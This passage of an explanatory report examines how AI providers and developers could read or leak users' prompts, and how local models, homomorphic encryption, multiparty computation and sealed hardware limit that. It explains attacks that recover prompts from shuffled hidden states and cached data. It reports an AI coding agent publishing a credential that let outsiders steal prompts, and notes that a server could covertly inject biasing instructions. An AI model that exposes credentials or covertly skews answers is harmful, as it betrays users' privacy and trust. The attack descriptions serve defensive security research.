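The Chinese developer MiniMax gave an innocent explanation for similar behaviour. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account, MiniMax announced on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted and logged web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, and had automatically opened some of those addresses. MiniMax said it had switched the system off on the affected routes, deleted the logged addresses and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties. Scanning links for malicious sites is a normal security practice, but a customer who has paid for ZDR would reasonably expect the provider not to store parts of a prompt, and a private web address can be as sensitive as a password.

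Prompts that a provider keeps can also be stolen. Together AI, an American provider, had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly from four days in June and July 2026. The company said the collection was authorized. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent then published a credential that opened the private store, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoys.

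The software developer Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, called the ZDR flag "sort of a wish" and argued that providers had broken their promises, with no security breach. That describes the marketplace sellers fairly well but not the three thefts. Heavier penalties might deter a seller from logging prompts, but a provider that doesn't know about an intruder needs better security, or a design in which its servers never expose readable prompts.

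Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for a particular model. Dragos had flagged some of those providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It notified customers who might have been affected and said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It also began adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. By 1 December it had not named the three providers it removed, and they may not be the three that intruders stole from.

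This was much faster than a lawsuit, and losing access to OpenRouter's customers is a serious penalty. Regular canary tests could also raise the chance of discovery for every provider on the platform. But these tests catch only people and programs that use the bait. A provider that stored the prompts, trained a model on them or built advertising profiles from them would have no reason to log in to an empty AWS account. Dragos's results are therefore a minimum, and are least informative about exploitation by a careful developer.

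### When a developer has to prove a negative

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and it solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) covered the dispute over credit that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing unpublished work on the subject with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, said OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their work. OpenAI denied having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI said his prompts could not have influenced its model.

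Even if OpenAI is right, it can't easily prove its case. It would have to show that the prompts were not in any training data, that no employee working on the problem had read them and that none of the agents could reach them. OpenAI holds all the relevant records, and an outsider cannot tell whether they are complete. Buckmaster would have just as much trouble proving the opposite, because two groups working on the same problem may arrive at the same method, and a mathematical idea, unlike one of Dragos's keys, can have many sources. Buckmaster's accusation is also partly about what OpenAI heard, and protecting prompts would not settle that part.

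An honest developer may therefore want to give up access to users' text for its own benefit. If OpenAI had been unable to read the prompts, and outsiders could have confirmed this, it could have answered any suspicion about them much better.

### Outside inspectors

Inspectors can look at records that customers and rivals cannot. Large customers often ask a provider for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the provider's controls. The provider chooses and pays the firm. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the provider decides whether to include privacy. The auditor also checks a sample of procedures rather than every use of data, so a good report is modest evidence that nobody has misused data.

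Even legally required inspections can miss major problems. The FTC's 2012 order made Facebook hire outside assessors to review its privacy programme. PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that the programme was working effectively from 2015 to 2017, even though The Guardian had reported in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from millions of Facebook users.

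AI developers have recently given some inspectors much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

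These evaluators are in a better position than an accountant who visits once a year, and a damaging report from one of them would hurt the developer. But their purpose is to assess the risks of AI models and how developers manage them, and neither arrangement appears to make them responsible for checking what happens to users' conversations. METR's staff at Anthropic might come across a misuse of data, but that is a much weaker safeguard than having a duty to look for misuse and the records needed to find it. Giving them those records would also let more people read private chats.

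Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire have skills closer to what is needed to protect attention. Apollo tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine models' behaviour and inner workings. Such evaluators could test whether a developer had trained its assistant to favour one lender, if their agreements with the developer covered that question. The main difference from bank examiners is that these evaluators work under contracts the developer can decline to renew, while examiners' powers come from law and a bank cannot dismiss them.

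### Ownership and control

A developer can also write its aims into its legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company mainly have to serve its shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a benefit corporation must balance those interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, which would include users. But only shareholders, not users, can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to hold together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. They would also find it hard to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance these interests.

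Anthropic added a trust to this structure. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that trustees with no financial stake in the company would gain the power to elect a majority of its board. This could help if shareholders wanted to exploit users and the trustees objected. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also can't act on a misuse of data unless they know about it, and they depend largely on the company for information.

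At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated conditions before letting OpenAI adopt this structure in October 2025, so public officials have some power to enforce it. But legal control can be hard to use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board that tried to stop a profitable use of users' data might meet similar resistance, since many employees own shares.

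None of these structures forbids any particular use of data. A director could sincerely believe that training on private chats benefits humanity by improving the model. A company can also drop its structure without users noticing. xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, began as a benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change in August 2025.

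## Models run on the user's own machine and models run on encrypted data

The thieves Dragos detected could copy prompts because the providers' servers had to read them. A developer can avoid holding readable prompts by letting people run the model on their own machines, or by having its servers compute on prompts that stay encrypted. A related method splits each prompt among several servers so that no single server can read it.

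### Running a model at home

To run a model locally, a person needs a copy of its weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others build a small model into a phone or an app. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so users can reach those models only through a server.

Memory is usually the main limit. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 4 gigabytes if the user rounds each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. In August 2025 the research organization Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and then cost under $2,500. Epoch warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for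 particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Phones can run only smaller models, but these are enough for some jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal.

The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but few people could run them at home. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also depends on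 the task, and was six to seven months on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

If Epoch's estimate for home hardware still holds, someone with a good gaming graphics card in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best hosted models were between December 2025 and June 2026. That is plenty for questions about a medical symptom or a loan. People who want an assistant to work alone for a day on a large software project would notice that it is less capable than the latest hosted models.

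### What can still leave the machine

The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data anywhere, but the app that runs them can. Many apps send their makers telemetry, which is automatic reporting on how people use the software and when it fails, and a poorly designed crash report may include the text the model was processing. If the assistant searches the web, the search company receives a query that may mention the lump. Some apps also pass difficult questions to a larger model in the cloud, and users may not notice which answers came from there.

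The journal app solstone shows how an app can handle this last case. Its makers want everyone to run its model locally, but some people's computers are too old. Those people can pay to send one piece of work at a time to the same model on special hardware in Microsoft's cloud, while the rest of the journal stays on their device (jer and extro, *confidential processing*, 2026). The app first checks what the cloud machine is running. If any check fails, it sends nothing, and the user has to do without that piece of work. This is inconvenient, but if the app switched to an ordinary server, anyone who could make a check fail could get the text.

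A local model also makes the user responsible for security. A thief who steals the laptop, or a criminal who infects it, may get the whole chat history. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes attacks that use physical signals from a device to recover a local model's answers and the approximate meaning of the user's prompts. An attacker would normally have to be near the device, so a hostile colleague is a greater risk here than a distant developer.

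### The power to update

Most apps update themselves. The developer signs a new version, and the device checks the signature and installs it. This check blocks updates from impostors, but it doesn't stop the developer from sending a harmful one.

Suppose an assistant has stored two years of conversations on a user's laptop, and its developer has promised that they will never leave the laptop. If the company then runs short of money or is sold, its management can issue an update that uploads everything. The developer kept its promise for two years, and because the user believed it, there is now far more to take. The stored conversations give the company a reason to break its promise, just as the houses in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example give the government a reason to break its promise not to protect them.

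For an app that updates itself, the cost of undoing the restraint (K in the formula G ≤ p × L + K) may be an afternoon's programming. The developer might also be able to send the altered version to only one person, and outside researchers would then probably never see it. Local inference with automatic updates is therefore a much weaker commitment than it appears, since a developer with no access to the text today can give itself access whenever it likes.

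Publishing the app's source code makes this riskier for the developer. The values that solstone accepts when it checks a cloud machine are part of its open-source release, so jer and extro say they cannot change them "without visibly shipping everyone a new release". That raises p, the chance of discovery, but leaves K low. Publishing the code also helps only if somebody reads it and the program people install was built from it.

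Users can protect themselves more thoroughly by getting the model and the app from different sources. For example, they can download Meta's Llama weights and run them in a program written by volunteers unconnected to Meta, with the program's internet access blocked. Meta then cannot update anything on that machine. The user still relies on the volunteers and on the maker of the operating system, which sends its own updates.

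Users who refuse updates go without security fixes, and even those who accept them may have to wait. When solstone's makers replaced their cloud software in November 2026, the old version, which had two known security flaws, kept serving users while their apps updated.

Publishing weights is the closest thing here to Schelling's example of burning a bridge to rule out retreat, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. But it can stop publishing new models, and the old ones will then fall further behind each month.

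### Computing on encrypted text

Unlike ordinary encryption, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. The result also stays encrypted until it reaches the user, so De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025), in *EncryptedLLM*, call FHE a natural way to stop a cloud provider from learning people's queries.

A toy example with addition shows how this works. A user owes $5,000 to one lender and $7,000 to another, and wants a server to add up these debts without learning them. Working in thousands, she picks two secret random numbers from 0 to 99, say 62 and 81. She adds one to each debt, keeps only the last two digits of each result, and sends the server 67 and 88. The server adds these to get 155, keeps only the last two digits, and returns 55. She subtracts both secret numbers, which gives −88, and adds 100 to bring the result back into range.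 The answer is 12, so she owes $12,000. The server learned nothing about the debts, because 67 could equally well have come from any number from 0 to 99.

This saves her no work, since she has to add up the secret numbers herself. FHE solves that problem. One secret key decrypts the result, whatever calculation the server did. The server can also multiply hidden numbers, and any calculation can be built from additions and multiplications. A private question to a language model would go through these steps:

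1. The user's device creates a secret key, which it keeps, and a set of evaluation keys, which it sends to the server. Evaluation keys allow the server to compute on encrypted numbers but not to read them.
2. The device turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts them with the secret key and sends the encrypted version, called ciphertext.
3. The server combines the ciphertext with the model's weights, layer by layer. It knows the weights, but every number that depends on the prompt stays encrypted.
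4. The server sends back the answer as ciphertext, and the device decrypts it.

The third step is the slow one. Practical FHE schemes hide each number partly by adding a small random error. The errors grow as the server calculates, especially when it multiplies, and would eventually make the answer impossible to recover. So the server regularly has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which shrinks the errors without revealing the numbers. Language models also use some functions that are neither sums nor products, which the server usually has to approximate.

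### Bel-0 and the shared key

On 30 November 2026 Belfort released Bel-0, which it describes as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta published in 2024, on eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives its speed as about two tokens per second, more than 20 times that of the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second, at which an answer of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, takes nearly four minutes.

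An answer couldn't be much longer than that, because Bel-0 allows 513 tokens for the prompt and answer together, with at most 128 for the prompt. It serves one person at a time and can't take follow-up questions. Belfort estimates that if several users shared a chip, a dollar would buy 2,800 tokens, so the 400-token answer would cost about 14 cents.

The model is also weak by current standards. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1 8B scores 26% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing would score about 25%. By July 2025, models small enough to run on a gaming card were scoring above 70%. For now, anyone who can afford the card will get better and faster answers by running a model at home. FHE is more promising for people who have only a phone. It also suits developers that want to keep their weights secret, because the weights never leave the server. Belfort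 plans versions with 27 and 70 billion weights, and aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

Bel-0 was a technical advance, but its public demo did not keep users' prompts secret from Belfort. Every user of the demo has the same secret key, and WIRED reported that the company stored it on its own server, although De Poorter wrote that only the user holds the key to read the answer. Belfort has also published the seed for this key, so anyone can regenerate the key and decrypt any ciphertext they obtain from the demo. Belfort's chat page invites people to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud", but also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

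Belfort disclosed all this and explained that it used one shared key to keep the free demo simple, because each secret key needs its own evaluation keys, which take up about 45 gigabytes on the server. Testers have already used Bel-0 with their own keys, and the company plans to give every user or organization a separate one. The encryption is the same either way, but Belfort could read prompts encrypted with the shared key if it chose to, while its servers can't read those encrypted with individual keys. Anyone assessing such a service should ask who generated the key and where the copies are before asking about the mathematics.

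Individual keys would not solve the problem of updates. The user's software handles the unencrypted prompt and holds the key, so users have to trust it. Bel-0's chat runs in a web page, and a browser normally fetches a page's code from the company's server at each visit. This gives the company even more opportunities to change the code than an app would, and a single altered page could send the company the key.

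Encryption also doesn't hide that someone made a request. The server's operator can see when it arrived, how large it was and the network address it came from.

### Splitting a prompt among several servers

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate something together without showing each other their data. The user with two debts could do this by splitting each debt into two random-looking shares. She splits 5 into 67 and 38, which add up to 105, or 5 if she keeps only the last two digits. She splits 7 into 88 and 19 in the same way. One server receives 67 and 88 and returns 55. The other receives 38 and 19 and returns 57. She adds the results to get 112, whose last two digits are again 12.

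Neither server has learned anything, but if they share their numbers, they can add 67 to 38 and find the first debt. The method therefore depends on the servers not colluding. A designer can add servers so that more of them must collude to read anything, but users still have to trust that enough of them won't.

That assumption is hard to check. Using two servers offers no protection from a developer that owns both. Using two separate companies is better, but one may buy the other, or both may rent their machines from the same cloud company. They could also exchange their shares of the secret without users noticing. If the user's device acts as one of the parties, the others can't reconstruct the secret without it, but the device then has to take part in the whole calculation.

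Many multiparty computation protocols for language models also assume that participants are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol exactly and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) defines the goal of multiparty computation more strictly, as protecting inputs even when some participants behave dishonestly. A developer willing to break its promise to users might break the protocol too.

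The other difficulty is speed. The servers can add shares easily, but they have to exchange messages for many of the model's other operations. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) write in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that such cryptographic methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

### Scrambling instead of encrypting

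Some researchers have tried to save time by scrambling the model's internal data instead of encrypting it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Three schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, let a server see hidden states in shuffled order. Their designers argued that nobody could try every possible order. Even a list of 20 numbers can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways, and hidden states are far longer.

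Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time. The attacker runs the same model on every token in its vocabulary, as if each were the first token of the prompt, and keeps the one whose hidden state matches the one visible to the server. It then tries every possible second token after that one, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 50-token prompt, this takes at most five million guesses, compared with 10²⁵⁰ to try every possible prompt. By trying likely tokens first, the researchers usually finished in about two minutes.

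If a scheme shuffles the numbers within a hidden state, the attacker sorts both lists from smallest to largest before comparing them. If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker looks for a match anywhere in the prompt. In tests on 1,000 prompts with each of two models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, this attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the prompts perfectly despite both kinds of shuffling, depending on the model and layer.

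A later version of this work, *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), found that the attack also worked against various defences that add random noise. It proposed a replacement called Cascade, which splits the prompt's tokens among several parties. Cascade resisted the new attack and earlier ones, but that is weaker evidence of security than a cryptographic proof, as the failure of the shuffling schemes had shown.

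Another attack defeats KV-Cloak, which protects the data a server saves to avoid repeating work while it processes a prompt. KV-Cloak shuffles each block of this data afresh but reuses its other secrets. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sent prompts that repeated a single token. This made every row of a block identical, so shuffling the rows changed only the position of one marker. For a block of 16 tokens, this reduces about 21 trillion possible arrangements to 16. By comparing these arrangements, they worked out the reused secrets and could then unscramble other people's blocks.

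They tried this on 3,000 real user prompts and recovered all the tokens in each block, though not their order. A language model then ordered them in a way that preserved most of the meaning. The attacker needs to read the saved data and send prompts protected by the same secrets. An operator may well be able to do both, although Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services reuse secrets. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw, and the researchers found the same weakness in PermLLM and one other defence.

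Unscrambled hidden states can also reveal the user's text. Some designs run part of a model on the user's device and the rest on a server, and send only hidden states between them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that operators should treat the final layer's hidden states as no less sensitive than the original text. Researchers are still proposing new scrambling methods, including one in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) that takes the 2025 attack into account. These methods may stop casual snooping, but a developer that relies on one can't yet truthfully tell users that it is unable to read their prompts.

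### The four tests

The table applies the first three tests for a safeguard to each design, as far as users' data is concerned.

| Design | Does it remove the option to exploit data? | Can outsiders see it? | Who can reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model with no internet access | Yes | Yes, the user can disconnect the machine | The user |
| Local app that updates itself | No, one update restores it | Partly, if the code is public | Whoever signs the updates |
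| FHE with a key only the user holds | Yes on the server, no in the user's software | Yes, if they can inspect the user's software | Whoever supplies that software |
| Multiparty computation | No, the parties can combine their shares | No, they can collude in private | Enough of the parties acting together |
| Scrambled hidden states | No | Researchers can test the method, and have broken several | The operator alone |

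FHE does unusually well on the second test. Outsiders don't need to inspect the server, because even a dishonest one can't read the prompt. They only need to examine the software on the user's side, which they can get a copy of.

On the fourth test, none of these designs protects attention. The developer of a local model at least can't change its bias later for one user, unless the app accepts updates. With FHE, a server could still add its own instruction to an encrypted prompt, such as to favour a certain lender. Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 offers no proof of correct computation, so the server could also run a different model and return its answer. The user would decrypt that answer normally and see no sign of the switch.

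## Confidential inference in sealed hardware

Bel-0 takes nearly four minutes to write 300 words because its server never decrypts the prompt. Confidential inference is much faster because the server decrypts the prompt and runs the model normally inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a running program and encrypts its memory. Before sending anything, the user's device checks an attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the code inside the TEE. If everything works, the operator cannot read the text its own machine is processing.

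### From power-on to answer

Several chip makers build TEEs, which differ in detail but follow much the same sequence of events. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, which seals a whole virtual machine. Cloud servers usually run many virtual machines under a program called a hypervisor, which can ordinarily read and change everything in their memory. AMD designed its TEE on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile, either because the cloud company is dishonest or because a criminal has taken control.

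When someone asks a service of this kind about the lump on their neck, the message depends on these steps:

1. The server starts a virtual machine. A small, separate security processor on the same chip creates an encryption key for that virtual machine alone. The chip encrypts data on its way out to the server's memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never gets the key.
2. The security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
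3. The software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and gives the security processor a hash of the public key.
4. The security processor signs an attestation that contains both the measurement and the hash of the public key. Its signing key comes from tiny fuses that AMD set when it made the chip.
5. The user's device checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with those of the programs it accepts. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
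6. The device encrypts the message so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The gateway passes it along without being able to decrypt it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the user's device.

The attestation includes the public key because otherwise an operator could show the device a genuine attestation from a sealed machine alongside a public key from an ordinary one, and the device would encrypt the message for the ordinary machine. The device also needs to know that the attestation is recent, because someone who has stolen an old private key could otherwise reuse the attestation that went with it. To check this, the device can send a random number and require the signed attestation to include it.

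Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory. The hypervisor decides where each page of a virtual machine's memory is stored, so it could replace a page with an older encrypted copy, which would decrypt normally. The program might then act on a setting that the user had since changed. AMD's hardware keeps its own record of which page belongs where and raises an error if the hypervisor swaps pages.

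The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off. Asad and colleagues note that no design can guarantee availability against whoever controls the power. A developer can therefore always escape this commitment by closing the sealed service and moving its users to an ordinary one. But if users' devices connect only to sealed servers, the developer has to change the app first, and people may notice.

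### Bringing in the GPU

Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which in most servers are separate from the main processor. The prompt has to pass from the main processor to the GPU, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covered only the main processor would leave the prompt exposed on the GPU.

One solution is a GPU with its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip in confidential mode. In the arrangement Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the main processor's TEE decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it in private memory. The GPU produces its own attestation and turns off debugging tools and performance counters, because an operator could use them to learn about the data. In another version, only the GPU holds the key, and the rest of the server just forwards encrypted data. If the GPU has no TEE, designers can attach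 it to the main processor's TEE as an extension.

The largest models need many GPUs, which constantly exchange data about the prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of the connections between GPUs out of their paper. NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell, added encryption for those connections.

Confidential mode slows inference only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that it slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and had almost no effect with large models and long texts. Some of these researchers work for Phala, which sells confidential inference. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on an H100, which also shrank as the workload grew. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data that moves between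 it and the main processor. A larger model does more arithmetic for each piece of data it receives, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

A service that loses 8% of its throughput needs about 9% more machines to serve the same number of people. That is a significant expense for a company with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but a tiny fraction of what fully homomorphic encryption would cost. Neither study tested a model with more than 70 billion weights, so their figures are weak evidence about the largest models, which run across many GPUs.

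### What an attestation proves

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", because it shows which program is running but not what the program does. If a developer writes server software that answers each question and sends a copy of the question to the advertising department, the hardware will still measure the program correctly and sign a genuine attestation. Somebody therefore has to examine the program itself. Companies can make this possible by publishing their code and keeping public logs of the versions they run.

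The term "confidential computing" also doesn't specify who is kept from seeing the data. A developer that rents machines from Amazon may put its model in a TEE so that Amazon can't steal the weights or read customers' prompts. But the developer's own program still handles the prompts inside the TEE, and it can save them if the developer wrote it to. Letting users verify the program and follow what it does with their data would bind the developer, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as optional. Without it, they write, users have to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company.

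AMD's measurement covers the virtual machine as it starts, but software can load other things later, including the system prompt. If the program fetches its system prompt each morning, the developer can add an instruction to recommend a particular lender without changing the measurement. A designer can prevent this by including the system prompt in the measured files, but users would then have to know what the prompt contains.

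The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, this includes the hypervisor, the monitoring tools and every administrator with enough access. AMD's design removes all of these from the base but still depends on the chip, its built-in software and the program inside the virtual machine. It also depends on AMD to keep its signing keys safe and not to build in a back door. Asad and colleagues say this exchanges trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one".

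Users also have to trust whoever has physical possession of the server. AMD's design assumes that a cloud company may use its hypervisor to spy on customers but won't open the server and attach probes to the memory. Researchers have carried out such physical attacks on current TEEs.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its phones, tablets and computers. It built the servers around its own chips and a cut-down version of its own operating systems. Apple's five requirements for the system go well beyond encrypting memory.

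"Stateless computation" means that the server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. The program deletes the data once it has sent the answer, and the system regularly clears the memory that handles requests in case a bug has left something behind. Each server also creates new random encryption keys for its storage whenever it restarts and never saves the old ones, so any user data that a faulty program wrote to the disk becomes unreadable.

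Apple also wanted "enforceable guarantees", which depend on technology and not on staff following rules. It therefore tried to keep as much equipment as possible out of the trusted computing base. The user's device encrypts the request directly for servers it has checked, so the machines that distribute traffic can't decrypt it. On the server, a security chip called the Secure Enclave loads an Apple-signed list of permitted programs. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running, so the server can't load unapproved code after it has started, which AMD's measurement doesn't rule out.

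Apple left out remote login and debugging tools to ensure "no privileged runtime access". Staff also can't turn on the developer mode found in Apple's other products, so even during an outage they have no emergency override that they could misuse.

Apple's fourth requirement, "non-targetability", is that an attacker can't single out one person's data without attacking the whole system. Ordinary servers often hold a password to the entire customer database, so breaking into one server can expose people who aren't using the service at the time. Private Cloud Compute's servers have no such database. A device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and anonymous routing hides the user's identity from the system that suggests the group. An attacker who broke into a single server might read some users' requests, but couldn't arrange to receive a particular politician's.

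The last requirement, "verifiable transparency", is the reason for the public record of software versions that users' devices check. Apple also publishes the software itself so that outside researchers can examine what the servers are running.

Outside researchers can catch Apple publishing bad software, but they would find it much harder to catch it certifying a bad chip. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components in each server, then seals it and activates a switch that detects tampering. Staff from several teams inspect the server again at the data centre while an observer from another company monitors the process. Apple then issues the certificate that users' devices look for. Because Apple designs the chip, runs the server, writes the software, vouches for the hardware and makes the devices that do the checking, the system depends on Apple's reputation more than its cryptography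 might suggest.

### Moving onto Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to another company's data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's newest models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. The most demanding requests, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software, now run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud, according to the paper. The five requirements stayed the same, but Apple had to meet them with equipment it did not design. It uses NVIDIA's confidential mode for the GPUs and Intel's TDX, which is similar to AMD's TEE, for the main processors. Google's Titan security chip provides another check on the servers.

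Apple added safeguards beyond these components to keep Google out. It treats all the software on the server, including the code built into the hardware, as part of the trusted computing base and applies its rules on publication and staff access to it. The keys that decrypt requests sit in a separate sealed virtual machine that receives no input from outside. Apple also keeps a public record of the hardware.

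The attestation of any component that could leak users' data if tampered with must rest on security hardware from at least two independent suppliers. In this respect, the Google version may bind Apple more tightly than the original. To fake the attestation, Apple would have to defeat another company's security hardware or get that company's help, much as Schelling's buyer would have to persuade the person holding his bet. But Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved.

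Apple said the new system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer. It did not list which protections would arrive last, so preview users could not know exactly which ones they had.

### How the services compare

Other companies have built similar systems. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarize or help write messages. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for some Pixel phone features, such as summaries of recordings. Confer is an AI assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. Cohere, an AI developer that sells mainly to businesses, offers Model Vault, which reserves computing capacity for each customer.

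OpenAI introduced Private Intelligence, a set of privacy features for businesses, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event, lists private inference among the features. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside attested environments, so OpenAI's engineers should be unable to read them. The product was in alpha and OpenAI had not set a price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网科技, 2026). As of 26 November, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers or a launch date, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (IT之家, 2026).

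| Service | Who runs the machines | What the company publishes | What users can check | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Apple, and Google for the most demanding requests | All server software in runnable form, and some source code | Their device confirms that the software is in Apple's public log, and researchers can inspect it | Owners of recent Apple devices |
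| Meta, Private Processing | Meta | A design paper, outside audits and hashes of its software | The app checks the attestation, but in late 2025 outsiders could not fully match the software to its source code | WhatsApp users, for some AI features |
| Google, Private AI Compute | Google | A technical summary and a summary of an outside audit | The phone checks the attestation, but in late 2025 outsiders had no source code to examine | Owners of some Pixel phones, for some features |
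| Confer | Confer | Source code and a log of releases | Anyone can rebuild the software and compare its hash with the attestation | Anyone who signs up |
| Cohere, Model Vault | Cohere, with capacity reserved for each customer | Product documentation | Depends on whether Cohere gives the customer attestations | Businesses |
| OpenAI, Private Inference | Not disclosed | A product page, but no technical design | OpenAI promises verifiable controls but has not explained publicly how customers would verify them | A few business customers |

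Reserved capacity, as in Model Vault, keeps a customer's data away from other customers. It doesn't protect the data from the company that manages the machines unless the hardware is also sealed with a TEE and the customer can check the attestation.

Apple's, Meta's and Google's services reach the most people, but mostly through particular features of a phone or messaging app. Confer and the models that Phala sells to software developers are closer to ChatGPT, since people can ask them anything. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on Raschka's measure, at $10 per million tokens of output. A 400-token answer would cost 0.4 cents, plus a small charge for the prompt. Belfort estimated that an answer of the same length from Bel-0, a far weaker model, would cost 14 cents. For someone who can't run a good model at home, sealed hardware is currently the cheapest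 way to get capable answers without relying only on the operator's promise.

### Anthropic's design paper

*Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out the principles and risks of building a confidential inference service. It does not describe a product, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have released a service based on it.

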